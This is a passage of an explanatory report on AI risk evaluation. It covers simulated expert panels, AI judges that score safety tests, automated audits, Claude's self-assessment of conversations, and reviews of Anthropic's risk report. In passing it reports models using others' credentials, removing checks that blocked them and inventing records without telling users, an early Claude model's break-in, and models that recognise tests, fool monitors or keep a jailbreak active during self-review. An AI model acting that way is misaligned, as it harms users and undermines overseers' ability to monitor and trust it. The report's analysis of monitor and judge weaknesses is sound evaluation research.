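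To test how the panel responded to evidence, they hid the names of the agents and the benchmark. The correlation fell from 0.97 to −0.22 on Cybench and from 0.92 to −0.40 on CyberGym, the third benchmark. The correlation can be negative because removing a high score from a list lowers the average of the rest, so a panel that relies on that average will guess low when it should guess high.

Most of the improvement came from the agents' names, while the benchmark descriptions alone made almost no difference. This shows that the panel used relevant knowledge, and that the task needed knowledge of particular AI systems. A model that has read a lot about such systems can place a new one between two it knows. There is no similar set of known cases for estimating how many criminal groups would take up ransomware if AI made it easier. The largest errors on CyberGym came when the hidden agent was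 better than all those shown, and estimates about future AI systems nearly always require the same kind of extrapolation beyond known systems.

These tests also left out the method's feedback rounds. Each panel estimated only once, with no summary or revision, so the high correlations provide no evidence that those rounds help.

### Three human studies repeated

Lorenz and Fritz then gave their panels the questions from three studies of human experts. The first was SaferAI's earlier pilot, in which the experts estimated the chance that a criminal group would succeed in creating malware, starting from 25 per cent without AI. GPT-5.1 came within 5.0 percentage points of one of the two human groups on average, but the two human groups were 16.6 points apart, which makes the match less impressive. The pilot was small, with seven people answering every question and about 15 minutes for each. Murray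 and colleagues excluded the answers of two experts who had misread the question.

The second study was SaferAI's nine-expert panel on ransomware. The simulated panels again stayed close to the human medians on probabilities but diverged from them on quantities. The table gives the final estimates for the most capable AI system the experts considered. The last row is the product of the first two.

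| | Without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Attempts per year in total | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

On these figures, switching from GPT-5.1 to Claude Opus 4.1 raises the estimated number of attacks nearly nineteenfold, from below the human experts' estimate to far above it. SaferAI's own simulated experts, which ran on another Claude model with different prompts, mostly gave lower estimates of quantities than the human experts did. An assessor therefore can't correct for the difference between simulated and human experts with a fixed multiplier.

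The panels' reasons do not show which figure to believe. Both models' answers included the same limits on growth, including law enforcement and a saturated market, but their estimates differed widely. Lorenz and Fritz sorted 1,862 written reasons from human and simulated experts into 11 patterns of argument. When they controlled for the panel and the question, the patterns explained only about 2 per cent more of the variation in the estimates.

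#### The ransom question

One gap between the simulated and human experts came from the wording of the question. According to the briefing, 30 per cent of victims pay a ransom, and the average payment is $550,000. The question was about the average ransom across all successful attacks. Four of the five simulated experts in each panel multiplied the two numbers and started from about $165,000. The human experts all started from $550,000, as the organisers had intended. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question to make this clear, every simulated expert started within 6 per cent of $550,000.

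The simulated experts' reading was arguably the more literal one, so this is hardly a failure of understanding. The lack of any mention of the calculation in Claude Opus 4.1's written explanations is more worrying. Lorenz and Fritz found it in the model's reasoning traces, the working it produces before its answer, after noticing the disagreement with the human panel. Without a human panel, nothing would have prompted them to look, and the ransom figure in the risk model would have been less than a third of the intended one.

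The feedback round made the problem worse. One persona in the Claude panel had started from the intended figure and answered $575,000. After receiving a summary in which one expert was described as notably higher than the others, it lowered its answer to $275,000, explaining that it was an outlier. The equivalent persona in the GPT-5.1 panel kept its answer and correctly suggested that the others were confusing two quantities.

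#### Ice sheets

The third study, published by Bamber and colleagues in 2019, used Cooke's procedure to obtain estimates from 22 specialists of how much the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets would add to sea level. For 2050 under high warming, the median human estimate was 120 millimetres, while both simulated panels gave about 65. Lorenz and Fritz describe the panels as tracking the human medians at near-term dates, but this is generous because 65 is barely more than half of 120. For 2300, GPT-5.1's estimate was still near half the human median, but Claude Opus 4.1's was close to it, and the two models' estimates differed by a factor of 2.6.

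Lorenz and Fritz also added measurements from after 2018 to the briefing and asked GPT-5.1 again. The new data covered only a few years and barely departed from the earlier trend, and the panel lowered its estimates by 11 to 28 per cent. Its median for 2300 under high warming fell from 1,178 to 941 millimetres. Somewhat lower estimates are a reasonable response to such data, but it is less clear that a few years of measurements justify a reduction of 237 millimetres for 2300. Lorenz and Fritz do not claim that the size of the change is right.

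#### Personas and base models

Most of the variation between simulated experts comes from the base model (the language model playing the personas), so five personas on one model don't amount to five separate opinions. In the repeat of the nine-expert study, personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After feedback, the difference between personas shrank to 0.5 points, but the difference between models was still 4.4. Replacing the specialists in the malware study with five identical "superforecaster" personas changed the average estimates by only 2 or 3 points.

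An assessor who wants a range of opinion should therefore use several base models before adding more personas, although models from different companies may still share errors. Disagreement between the models is also worth reporting. If the estimate from GPT-5.1 is 27 attackers and the estimate from Claude Opus 4.1 is 175, an average of 101 hides the exercise's most useful finding, that nobody knows this number well.

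### The effect of too little spread

Simulated experts' ranges are often too narrow, even when their best guesses are good. In the leave-one-out tests, their plausible ranges contained the true score in only 39 to 80 per cent of cases, depending on the benchmark. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) asked several models for population statistics with 95 per cent intervals, and far fewer than 95 per cent of those intervals contained the true value. Larger models were more accurate, but longer reasoning did not consistently improve accuracy or calibration.

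Narrow ranges do a lot of damage in a risk model because the model multiplies its inputs. Suppose the harm is the product of five independent factors, each with a lognormal distribution, which means that the factor's logarithm follows a bell curve. If each natural logarithm has a standard deviation of σ, then for the product

95th percentile / median = exp(1.645 × √5 × σ)

The table compares two panels that give the same median for every factor. The first has the right spread, σ = 1, and the second has half that, σ = 0.5.

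| | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent range for each factor | median divided or multiplied by 5.2 | median divided or multiplied by 2.3 |
| 95th percentile of the product | about 40 times the median | about 6 times the median |
| Mean of the product | about 12 times the median | about 1.9 times the median |
| Chance that the product exceeds 40 times its median | 1 in 20 | about 1 in 2,000 |

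The second panel would pass any test that scored only its best guesses. But it understates the average harm by a factor of more than six, and it understates the chance of an extreme outcome, which an assessor of catastrophic risk cares about most, by a factor of about a hundred.

The true figure could be worse, because the factors are rarely independent. Jackson and colleagues point out that AI capabilities tend to rise together, so a system that helps more than expected with one step of an attack will probably help more with the others. Most current risk models don't account for this. If every pair of the five logarithms had a correlation of 0.5, with σ still at 1, the 95th percentile would be about 580 times the median. SaferAI draws all the factors from one expert at a time, which captures part of this effect, but only to the extent that its experts really differ.

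Feedback rounds narrow the spread further, as they did with the personas. Lorenz and Fritz therefore treat first-round spread and disagreement between base models as better signs of uncertainty than the final spread. SaferAI's human experts became less certain as they considered more capable AI systems, and put more weight on extreme losses. Its simulated experts showed no such pattern, although estimates about systems that do not exist yet should be less certain than estimates about existing ones.

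*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* uses conformal prediction to correct intervals that are too narrow. In the usual form of this method, the analyst collects questions with known answers, measures how far the true values fall outside the model's intervals, and widens all future intervals by the amount that would have covered 95 per cent of those answers. The correction works, but its guarantee holds only if the new questions are like the old ones. An analyst who widened the intervals using population statistics would have no guarantee for estimates of the number of attackers in a world with much better AI.

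### From proxy tasks to real risks

That gap between the questions people can check and the ones they care about affects the whole case for simulated experts. A panel could predict benchmark scores perfectly but put every real-world probability of success at half its true value. It would still pass the leave-one-out tests, its estimates would move in the right direction when someone added evidence, and its reasons could be sensible. Comparing its estimates with those of human experts might not reveal the error either, because the human and simulated panels' estimates in the malware study ranged from 38 to 82 per cent on the hardest task.

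Passing the test is still some evidence that a method is accurate, but how strong depends on how easily an inaccurate method could pass. Suppose half of all candidate methods would be accurate on the real target, and that all the accurate ones pass. If 5 per cent of the inaccurate ones also pass, a method that passes has about a 95 per cent chance of being accurate. If 60 per cent of the inaccurate ones pass, the chance is only about 63 per cent. The second case seems closer to the truth, because predicting one benchmark score from a list of others is very different from estimating criminals' behaviour.

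Lorenz and Fritz largely accept this. They call their tests a partial validation, say that none of them can be final proof, and point out that elicitation from people has the same limitation. They are right about that, since Cooke's seed questions are also a proxy for the questions that matter. They claim only that the method is suited to estimating well-specified quantities from a briefing to fill in a risk model.

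The comparison with Cooke suggests a test that no one has yet given simulated experts. His seed questions come from the expert's own field and check stated ranges as well as best guesses, and language models have done worst on ranges. In the ice-sheet study, Lorenz and Fritz gave all their simulated experts equal weight. An assessor could instead ask several base models the same seed questions and weight each model by its results, provided the answers became known only after the models' training data ended.

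Agreement with people is also limited evidence of accuracy, because the people may be wrong. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* describes a study with 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters. The median specialist put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that most participants did not expect AI to match such a team until after 2030, but that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. A simulated panel that matched these participants' forecasts of the date would have been just as wrong.

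The 22 experts at Jackson and colleagues' workshop were divided over simulated experts. Some worried that the approach was too new and had too little evidence behind it. There was also strong interest in finding out whether it could work, because so few people understand both AI and a field such as biosecurity. The workshop paper calls the high correlations promising but says that absolute accuracy remains unproven. It also cites research which found that different models give different estimates, and that language models estimate better on well-documented subjects, which do not include catastrophes that have never happened.

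Jackson and colleagues also raise the question of legitimacy. A minister may accept a number from a panel of named scientists and reject the same number from a language model, even if the model has the better record. Jackson and colleagues suggest combining simulated estimates with human oversight. That would help most if human experts independently answered a sample of the questions, as in the ransomware scenario. SaferAI's check, in which a specialist looked through the finished values for implausible ones, is much weaker, because a reviewer who finds 27 attackers plausible might have found 175 plausible too.

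The group testing these methods is also small. Fritz co-authored SaferAI's cyber report, and several of the workshop paper's authors work at SaferAI. Such overlap is common in a new field and is no reason to distrust the results, but a replication by an unconnected team would add more evidence than another test by the same group.

Some of the numbers could be checked against experiments. In an uplift study, researchers give only some participants access to an AI system and compare how well the two groups do at a task. Jackson and colleagues propose using such studies to validate parts of a risk model. If a simulated panel estimates that AI raises novices' success at one step from 20 to 30 per cent, a trial of that step could test the estimate. But a trial cannot measure how many people would attempt an attack or how often they would try, the quantities on which the simulated panels disagreed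 most.

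## AI judges that score safety tests

SaferAI's risk models start from an AI system's score on a benchmark. A short program can score a capture-the-flag exercise, because the system either retrieves the hidden text or fails to. Few other safety tests are so simple to score. In a dangerous-capability test, the system might write a two-page reply to a request for help with a laboratory procedure. An alignment test, which looks at what a system tends to do, might produce a record of 300 actions. An AI judge, a model that scores another model's output or its own, now often reads this material and decides whether it was dangerous.

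Evaluators use AI judges mainly because safety tests produce more transcripts than people can read. Running 200 scenarios 25 times each produces 5,000 transcripts, which would take one person more than 800 hours to read at ten minutes each. The next version of the system would require the same amount of reading again. Few people can tell a working biological protocol from one that only looks plausible, and those experts have other work to do. Some uses also leave hardly any time for human readers. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tracking flags for misaligned behaviour throughout reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The company uses these flags to help decide whether to continue, change or pause a training run.

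### From transcript to verdict

Suppose a company wants to know how often its agent does something the user has forbidden. Each test run produces a transcript of the instructions, the agent's actions and the results. The evaluators write a rubric, which might count a run as unsafe if the agent takes a forbidden action, even if it admits this afterwards. They give the judge, an AI model, the rubric and one transcript at a time, and it returns either a label or a score from 1 to 5, which is converted to a label using a cut-off. The share of runs labelled unsafe is the aggregate rate, which the company compares with a threshold.

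A bad rubric can invalidate the result even if the judge applies it perfectly. Ryan reports an example from Anthropic in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. A model that refuses every question about suicide does well on a test that counts refusals, but it gives no support to a person in crisis, so the test lacks construct validity.

A judge's errors matter most when they move the measured rate across a safety threshold. Murray and colleagues describe the usual practice at AI companies as "if-then", meaning that a test result above a certain level triggers a set of precautions. Suppose the level is 1.5 per cent, and 112 of 10,000 runs are really unsafe. A judge with 90 per cent recall and 99 per cent specificity (the shares of unsafe and safe runs that it labels correctly) would flag about 101 of the unsafe runs and 99 safe ones. The company would measure a rate of 2 per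 cent and add precautions that its own rule did not require. The opposite error is worse. If a judge never raised a false alarm but missed half the unsafe runs, a system with a true rate of 2.5 per cent would be measured at 1.25 per cent, and the company would not add the precautions that its rule required.

An error of a given size matters more when the behaviour being measured is rare. Anthropic lowered a published score for Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of web research, from 83.97 to 83.73 per cent after improved detection software found three more answers that the model had reached in unintended ways. That change of 0.24 points is negligible for a score this high, but it would be about an eighth of the total if the test were measuring dangerous behaviour that occurred 2 per cent of the time.

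People can also interpret a score before reaching a verdict. In one test of an influence campaign, a version of Claude Mythos 5.1 trained to be helpful without the usual refusals scored in the range associated with one of Anthropic's thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared to be too easy to separate strong models and its targets were simulated people. Those reasons are fair, but simulated targets make reassuring scores equally doubtful, so a company that sets aside high scores for this reason should set aside low ones too.

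### Agreement with human raters

The usual evidence for a judge is that it agrees with people. Raw agreement can flatter it, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose a judge and an expert each call 90 per cent of answers harmful. They would agree on 82 per cent by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so if they actually agree on 88 per cent, kappa is only 0.33.

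Several recent papers compare AI judges with human raters on safety tests. *FUSE* (2026) tests dangerous capabilities, with specialists in chemical and biological safety as the human raters. *MHSafeEval* (2026) covers harm in mental-health counselling, and *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) covers agents that change as they work. *Chain of Risk* (2026) uses judges to score a model's reasoning as well as its final answers. *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025) uses the majority verdict of five judges to score models that handle sound and video.

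| Paper | Human raters | Sample | Agreement with AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| *FUSE* | Three specialists | 50 transcripts and 50 answers | Rank correlation 0.78 and 0.63 |
| *MHSafeEval* | Two specialists | 86 to 91 answers | κ from 0.33 to 0.39 |
| *Your Agent May Misevolve* | PhD students in AI safety | 25 cases for each of two models | κ 0.72 and 0.82 |
| *Chain of Risk* | Three annotators | 80 examples | κ 0.71 and 0.74 |
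| *Omni-SafetyBench* | Majority of three annotators | 500 examples | κ 0.82 overall, 0.78 for "harmful" |

The rows use different measures, so they are not strictly comparable, but the two studies with specialists in the hazard itself are the least reassuring. The MHSafeEval judge agreed with its experts on 78 to 87 per cent of answers. The paper calls this strong alignment, but the kappas are low. Kappa falls when nearly all the answers belong to one class, so the judge may be better than its kappas suggest. Separate figures for recall and specificity would be more useful to an assessor than percentage agreement or kappa.

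In FUSE, the judge put the items in roughly the same order as the specialists but scored them higher, on average by 23.8 points for how well a model's defences held and 18.4 points for how harmful an answer was. A transcript that the specialists would give 45 for defence would get about 69 from the judge, enough to pass a threshold of 60. The gap on defence was widest for the least safe transcripts. The specialists agreed closely with one another, so disagreement among them can't explain these gaps. FUSE therefore relies on its judge only to compare models, a sensible limit that rules out using the scores against a fixed threshold.

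AI judges agree better with human annotators when the harm is obvious. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) reports kappas between 0.81 and 0.84 for safe-or-unsafe labels in Hindi, Bengali and Marathi. Its annotators and judge used the same policy and scoring guide, so the figures show that the judge applied the rules as people did, but not that the rules were right. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found judges better at spotting explicit harms such as violence, and generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. Help with a catastrophic weapon may look more like unsafe financial advice, because it can be calm and technical, and only a specialist would know that it works.

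Most of these samples are also too small to estimate recall precisely. If a judge catches 36 of 40 unsafe answers, its measured recall is 90 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 76 to 97 per cent.

### Audits by one model of another

A fixed set of tests covers only the failures that somebody thought to test for. In an automated audit, a model looks for new ones. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, is a typical example. A researcher writes a short instruction, such as to find out whether the target model will hide a mistake from its user. An auditor model then plays the user, makes up the results of any tools the target calls, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try a different approach. A judge model scores the finished transcript.

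OpenAI runs auditor agents that change the task and surroundings in response to what the tested model does. These agents have found models using other people's credentials to finish a task, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing replacement records without telling the user. When a finding exposes a gap in the fixed tests, OpenAI validates it and then builds a new test from it. Validating first is sound because it removes a judge's false alarms before they can affect comparisons between models.

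An audit is good evidence that a failure can happen but poor evidence of how often it does. If an auditor tries 50 variations and one succeeds, the 2 per cent rate depends as much on the auditor's persistence as on the target. An audit that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because the auditor may not have found the right situation, the target may have recognised the invented tool results as a test and behaved differently, or the judge may have missed what happened. If the auditor brings out a hidden fault in 40 per cent of audits and the judge recognises it in 90 per cent of those, only 36 per cent of audits find the fault. Validating the judge would reveal almost none of that weakness. Researchers can measure the detection rate of the whole audit by training a known fault into a model and counting how many audits find it.

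Developers already use audits in their safety arguments. As part of an alignment assessment, Anthropic reported that in its automated audit, Mythos 5.1 was slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour but better than Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases one argument that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely on the alignment assessment of the models it covers. A ranking of models doesn't support that claim by itself, since the best of several models could still be unsafe.

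### Length, position and self-preference

In the classic experiments on judges' biases, a model chose the better of two answers. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, had each model judge the same pair in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65 per cent of cases and Claude-v1 in only 24 per cent. When the verdict changed, the model usually favoured whichever answer came first. To test for length bias, they took 23 answers that contained a list and padded each one with a reworded copy of the same list. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91 per cent of the time, while GPT-4 did so only 9 per cent.

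Those models are long obsolete, and they differed so much from one another that none of the figures can be applied to a current judge. Sensitivity to order has not entirely gone away. Ryan reports that Anthropic warned in November 2026 that the order of answer options can change the results of safety tests. The warning concerns models taking tests, but the judges are models of the same kind. Position matters less when a judge scores one transcript at a time, as it does in most safety tests. Length could matter more, because a refusal with three pages of explanation may not get the same score as a short one. An evaluator can easily check for both effects by reordering the options in the rubric and adding harmless text to some transcripts.

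Self-preference is the most awkward of the three for safety work, because companies often test their models using their own models as judges. Anthropic has described doing this, with human review as an additional check. Zheng and colleagues saw signs of self-preference but had too little data to be sure. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) gives stronger evidence from summaries of news articles. The better models were trained to recognise their own writing, the more they preferred it.

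A judge's preference for its own answers may be justified if those answers are better. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used questions with checkable answers to separate justified from unjustified preference. Stronger models were often right to prefer their own answers, but when those answers were wrong, they showed more bias towards them than weaker models did. Longer reasoning before the verdict reduced this bias. More capable judges therefore make fewer such errors overall, but the remaining errors occur where the judge makes the same mistake as the model it is judging.

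One remedy is to use an outside evaluator. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own misalignment tests on each other's public models. This takes the scoring out of the developer's control, though each company still chooses which tests to run on its rival.

### Correcting the observed rate

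If an assessor knows a judge's recall and specificity, simple algebra can remove the average effect of its errors. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the derivation. Let θ be the true rate of unsafe transcripts, q₁ the recall and q₀ the specificity. The judge's flags consist of the unsafe transcripts it catches and the safe ones it wrongly flags, so the observed rate is

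p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

Solving for the true rate gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this estimator in 1978. With an observed rate of 2 per cent, recall of 0.90 and specificity of 0.99, it gives

θ = (0.02 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.01 / 0.89 ≈ 0.011

The true rate is about 1.1 per cent, and nearly half the flags are false alarms. The formula works only if the judge flags unsafe transcripts more often than safe ones, a condition that *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states. A judge that barely meets this condition is of little use. With recall of 0.60 and specificity of 0.50, the formula's denominator is 0.1, so a one-point error in the observed rate changes the estimated true rate by ten points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns of this instability.

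The judge's true recall and specificity are unknown, so *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating both from a calibration set of human-labelled transcripts and publishing a confidence interval with the corrected rate. For rare behaviour, the corrected rate depends mostly on the specificity. If the specificity were 0.98 instead of 0.99, false alarms would account for the whole 2 per cent and the corrected rate would be zero. If it were 1, the corrected rate would be 2.2 per cent. Suppose the calibration set has 200 safe transcripts and the judge wrongly flags 2 of them. The 95 per cent interval for the false-alarm rate runs from about 0.1 to 3.6 per cent, which is compatible with a true rate between zero and about 2.1 per cent. If the false-alarm rate is above 2 per cent, the formula gives a negative answer, a sign that one of the inputs is wrong.

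#### A new model with old error rates

A judge's error rates may well differ between the models it scores, because recall and specificity depend on the transcripts as well as on the judge. A newer model's harmful answers may be subtler, for example, and its refusals may discuss the danger in more detail. Measuring a judge once and reusing the results for every later model avoids the expense of labelling new calibration sets, but *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* points out that this assumes the error rates stay the same.

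Suppose the judge had 90 per cent recall on an old model with a true unsafe rate of 2 per cent. The new model's true rate is 3 per cent, but its failures are harder to spot, so the judge's recall falls to 50 per cent. Specificity stays at 99 per cent.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Observed rate | 2.8% | 2.5% |
| Rate after correction with the old figures | 2.0% | 1.7% |

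The company would announce an improvement even though unsafe behaviour had risen by half. A fall in specificity would make the new model look less safe than it is. If the new model never did anything unsafe but its long refusals set off the judge 2 per cent of the time, a correction using the old figures would still estimate the rate of unsafe behaviour at 1.1 per cent. The judge's output would not reveal either mistake, so someone has to label transcripts from the new model.

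### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference uses a small human-labelled sample from the model under test and many AI labels from the same model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* gives a version called PPI++:

θ = human rate in sample + λ × (judge's rate in the other transcripts − judge's rate in sample)

The human labels supply the estimate, and the judge's labels correct for an unlucky sample. Suppose people read 500 transcripts, chosen at random, and find 6 unsafe ones, a rate of 1.2 per cent. The judge flags 2.4 per cent of those 500 but only 2.0 per cent of 10,000 others. The sample therefore seems to contain slightly more trouble than usual, and the estimate should come down. With λ at 0.5, it becomes

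1.2 + 0.5 × (2.0 − 2.4) = 1.0 per cent

The analyst chooses the λ that makes the estimate most precise. This value is near 1 for an excellent judge and near 0 for a useless one, in which case the estimate is just the human result. For a judge with the recall and specificity in the earlier example, it is about 0.5.

This method doesn't require the judge's error rates from any earlier model, and a poor judge makes the estimate less precise without biasing it much. But the sample must be random and the human labels must be right. The gain in precision is modest for rare behaviour. With that judge and 10,000 extra transcripts, 500 human labels give as much precision as nearly 900 would alone, and the 95 per cent interval around the estimate of 1.0 per cent runs from roughly 0.3 to 1.7 per cent. If the threshold were 1.5 per cent, the company would need to pay for more labels to tell whether the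 model's rate was above or below it.

### Claude's assessment of its own conversations

Anthropic now uses AI judges on real conversations as well as tests. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses each conversation right after it replies. The system adds a short instruction to reflect on the conversation's safety, and Claude reports whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, with a one-sentence explanation. Users don't see this report. According to BusinessToday's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*, the method has run on much of Claude's traffic since June and only flags conversations for review, while other safeguards block harmful ones.

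The method needs little extra computing because the model has already processed the conversation and still holds the intermediate results in memory. Prothom Alo's *অনৈতিক আচরণ শনাক্ত হলে গোপনে কথোপকথন পর্যালোচনা করবে ক্লড*, a Bengali news report, puts the extra computing below 2 per cent, compared with about 24 per cent for an earlier Anthropic safeguard. It also describes a test where researchers left certain fraud and cyberattack examples out of the training data, and Claude still caught 90 per cent of them. In August, the method identified more than 100,000 incidents related to child sexual abuse that involved a single customer.

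On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78 per cent of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94 per cent of the high-priority ones, at a 1 per cent false-positive rate. The classifier was also a prompted language model, so the 78 per cent measures agreement between two AI systems. It equals recall only if the classifier is right about every conversation.

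Suppose the classifier's flags are all correct but it finds only 80 per cent of harmful conversations. Self-assessment catches 78 per cent of those, or about 62 per cent of all harmful conversations, plus an unknown share of the ones the classifier misses. The true recall of self-assessment could be anywhere from 62 to 82 per cent, and it would be near the bottom of that range if both systems tended to miss the same conversations.

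The false-positive rate has the reverse problem, because it counts harmful conversations that the classifier missed as mistakes by self-assessment. If the classifier flags 1,000 of a million conversations, self-assessment would flag 780 of those and about 10,000 others. If 200 of the others were harmful, they would still count as false positives. This is a real possibility, because Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods did not identify. Putting 0.78 and 0.99 into the Rogan–Gladen formula would not correct for this, because the result would estimate how often the classifier would flag a conversation, not how often people misuse Claude.

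Anthropic had a more reliable reference for an earlier classifier, which detects questions about nuclear weapons, because it tested the classifier on synthetic exchanges already known to be harmful or harmless. The classifier detected 94.8 per cent of the harmful ones with no false positives, but invented exchanges may be easier to classify than real ones. For self-assessment, staff could label a random sample of real conversations from each group: those flagged by both systems, by only one and by neither. The last group is by far the largest and would take the most reading.

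Even a good figure for ordinary traffic might not hold against a determined attacker. O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, argues that a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past a model's safety training, may still be working when the same model reviews the exchange. A separate classifier has less context about the conversation but is isolated from the compromised model. The concern is plausible because another Claude monitor missed nearly all of the malicious package attack when it read the attacking model's claims that the environment was simulated. Testers could measure the effect by collecting jailbreaks that succeed against Claude and counting how many of the resulting conversations Claude flags in self-assessment.

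## Models that review assessments of themselves

Claude's self-assessments cover single conversations, but Anthropic has also had Claude review Anthropic's own August 2026 risk report, which describes how dangerous the company's models are. One section covers misalignment in high-stakes settings, meaning the danger that a model with unintended goals or habits will do serious harm when it has access to important systems.

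### Claude's review of the August risk report

The misalignment section runs to more than 60 pages and rests on eight claims. Anthropic argues, for example, that its models probably have limited ability to act covertly, that they are very unlikely to have severe and pervasive misalignment that its tests missed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from misalignment that appears only in some contexts. The company rated the overall risk as low, up from very low in February. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) attributes the change to the recent cybersecurity incidents. According to The Next Web, Anthropic thought its written arguments probably still supported "very low" but raised the rating because it had become less certain.

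Before publishing its assessment, Anthropic had an instance of Claude Mythos 5, one of the models under assessment, review the draft with access to internal Slack channels, documents and code. Anthropic wanted to know whether the draft misrepresented what its staff knew, left things out or redacted too much. Claude finished in 24 minutes. It first disclosed a conflict of interest, since it was a Claude model reviewing Anthropic's assessment of Claude models. It then described the section as candid and largely faithful, but made three criticisms.

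- One part of the section was "more reassuring than the full record supports".
- The section relied on a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training. That mechanism had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked into the training data.
- Anthropic had completely redacted an incident that Claude considered among the most informative about the models' alignment. Claude argued that the company could have published an abstracted version.

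The leak matters because a model that has seen a test during training may do well on it for that reason alone. Claude also disclosed that senior people at Anthropic had argued on both sides of the decision to raise the risk rating, which the rating alone would not have shown.

Anthropic published the criticisms and called them fair, though the incident stayed redacted. Anthropic also said the first two criticisms would have been worth addressing in more detail with more time.

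Anthropic had responded to human reviewers in much the same way a year earlier, conceding points but publishing anyway. In 2025 it published a pilot report on sabotage risk together with reviews by METR and by its internal Alignment Stress-Testing Team. It largely agreed with both reviews, but chose to release the report as it stood rather than wait for consensus on difficult questions.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi credits Anthropic with revealing a lot that it did not have to, some of it alarming. He gives this credit on the assumption that the company is not silently leaving out the worst. The best reason to have Claude review the report is that a reviewer with access to internal messages can at least partly test that assumption, which outsiders can hardly do.

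### How a faithful report can still be wrong

Anthropic asked Claude to compare the draft with what the company knew. A draft could pass that comparison even if the company had overlooked something important.

Anthropic has acknowledged, for example, that its February report did not consider the company's human feedback platforms as a source of risk. The filters against biological weapons were not running on those platforms at the time, and the company has now raised its rating of the risk in February from very low to low. A reviewer who compared the February draft with the company's beliefs would probably have found no discrepancy, because the people writing the report did not know that the filters were not running.

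The January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 is similar. Anthropic did not discover it until August, so a report written before then that omitted it would still have been faithful to everything the company knew.

A reviewer could catch some of these gaps by asking a broader question, such as which of the systems Claude runs on are missing from the draft. Someone with access to the code might have noticed the setting that turned the filters off. But Claude would have needed a reason to look there, and in August it was asked about the draft.

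### METR's review of the same section

METR published its own review of the misalignment section on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal version of the risk report. They had no access to Slack or the code. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions. After hearing from Anthropic, METR made some minor changes, mostly to wording, but did not change its conclusions.

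METR's verdict, as thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, sums it up, was that the methodology was questionable but the risk was low.

| | Claude Mythos 5 | METR, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Draft, internal messages, documents and code | Internal version of the report |
| Main comparison | The draft with what Anthropic knew | Anthropic's conclusion with the argument for it |
| Time or effort | 24 minutes | "Relatively lightweight" |
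| Relation to Anthropic | One of the models under assessment | Independent organisation |
| Control over publication | Anthropic published the review in its own report | METR published, subject to Anthropic's veto and redactions |
| Overall view | Candid and largely faithful | Risk low, methodology open to question |
| Particular contribution | Failures of the data mechanism, the case against one redaction, the internal disagreement over the rating | An outside judgement of the method |

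The two reviews barely overlap, so their agreement that the report was broadly acceptable is weaker evidence than it sounds. METR could not check the report against messages it had never seen, and it could not have learned from the report that senior staff disagreed about the rating unless Anthropic had included that. Claude could do both, but it had not been asked whether eight claims of this kind are a good way to estimate the risk.

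Neither reviewer could establish that Anthropic's records were complete. For the rating to be well founded, the records must show what the models did, the report must reflect the records, and the conclusion must follow from the report. If each of these conditions had an independent 95 per cent chance of holding, the chance that all three held would be about 86 per cent. Claude's review mainly bears on whether the report reflects the records, and METR's on whether the conclusion follows from the report.

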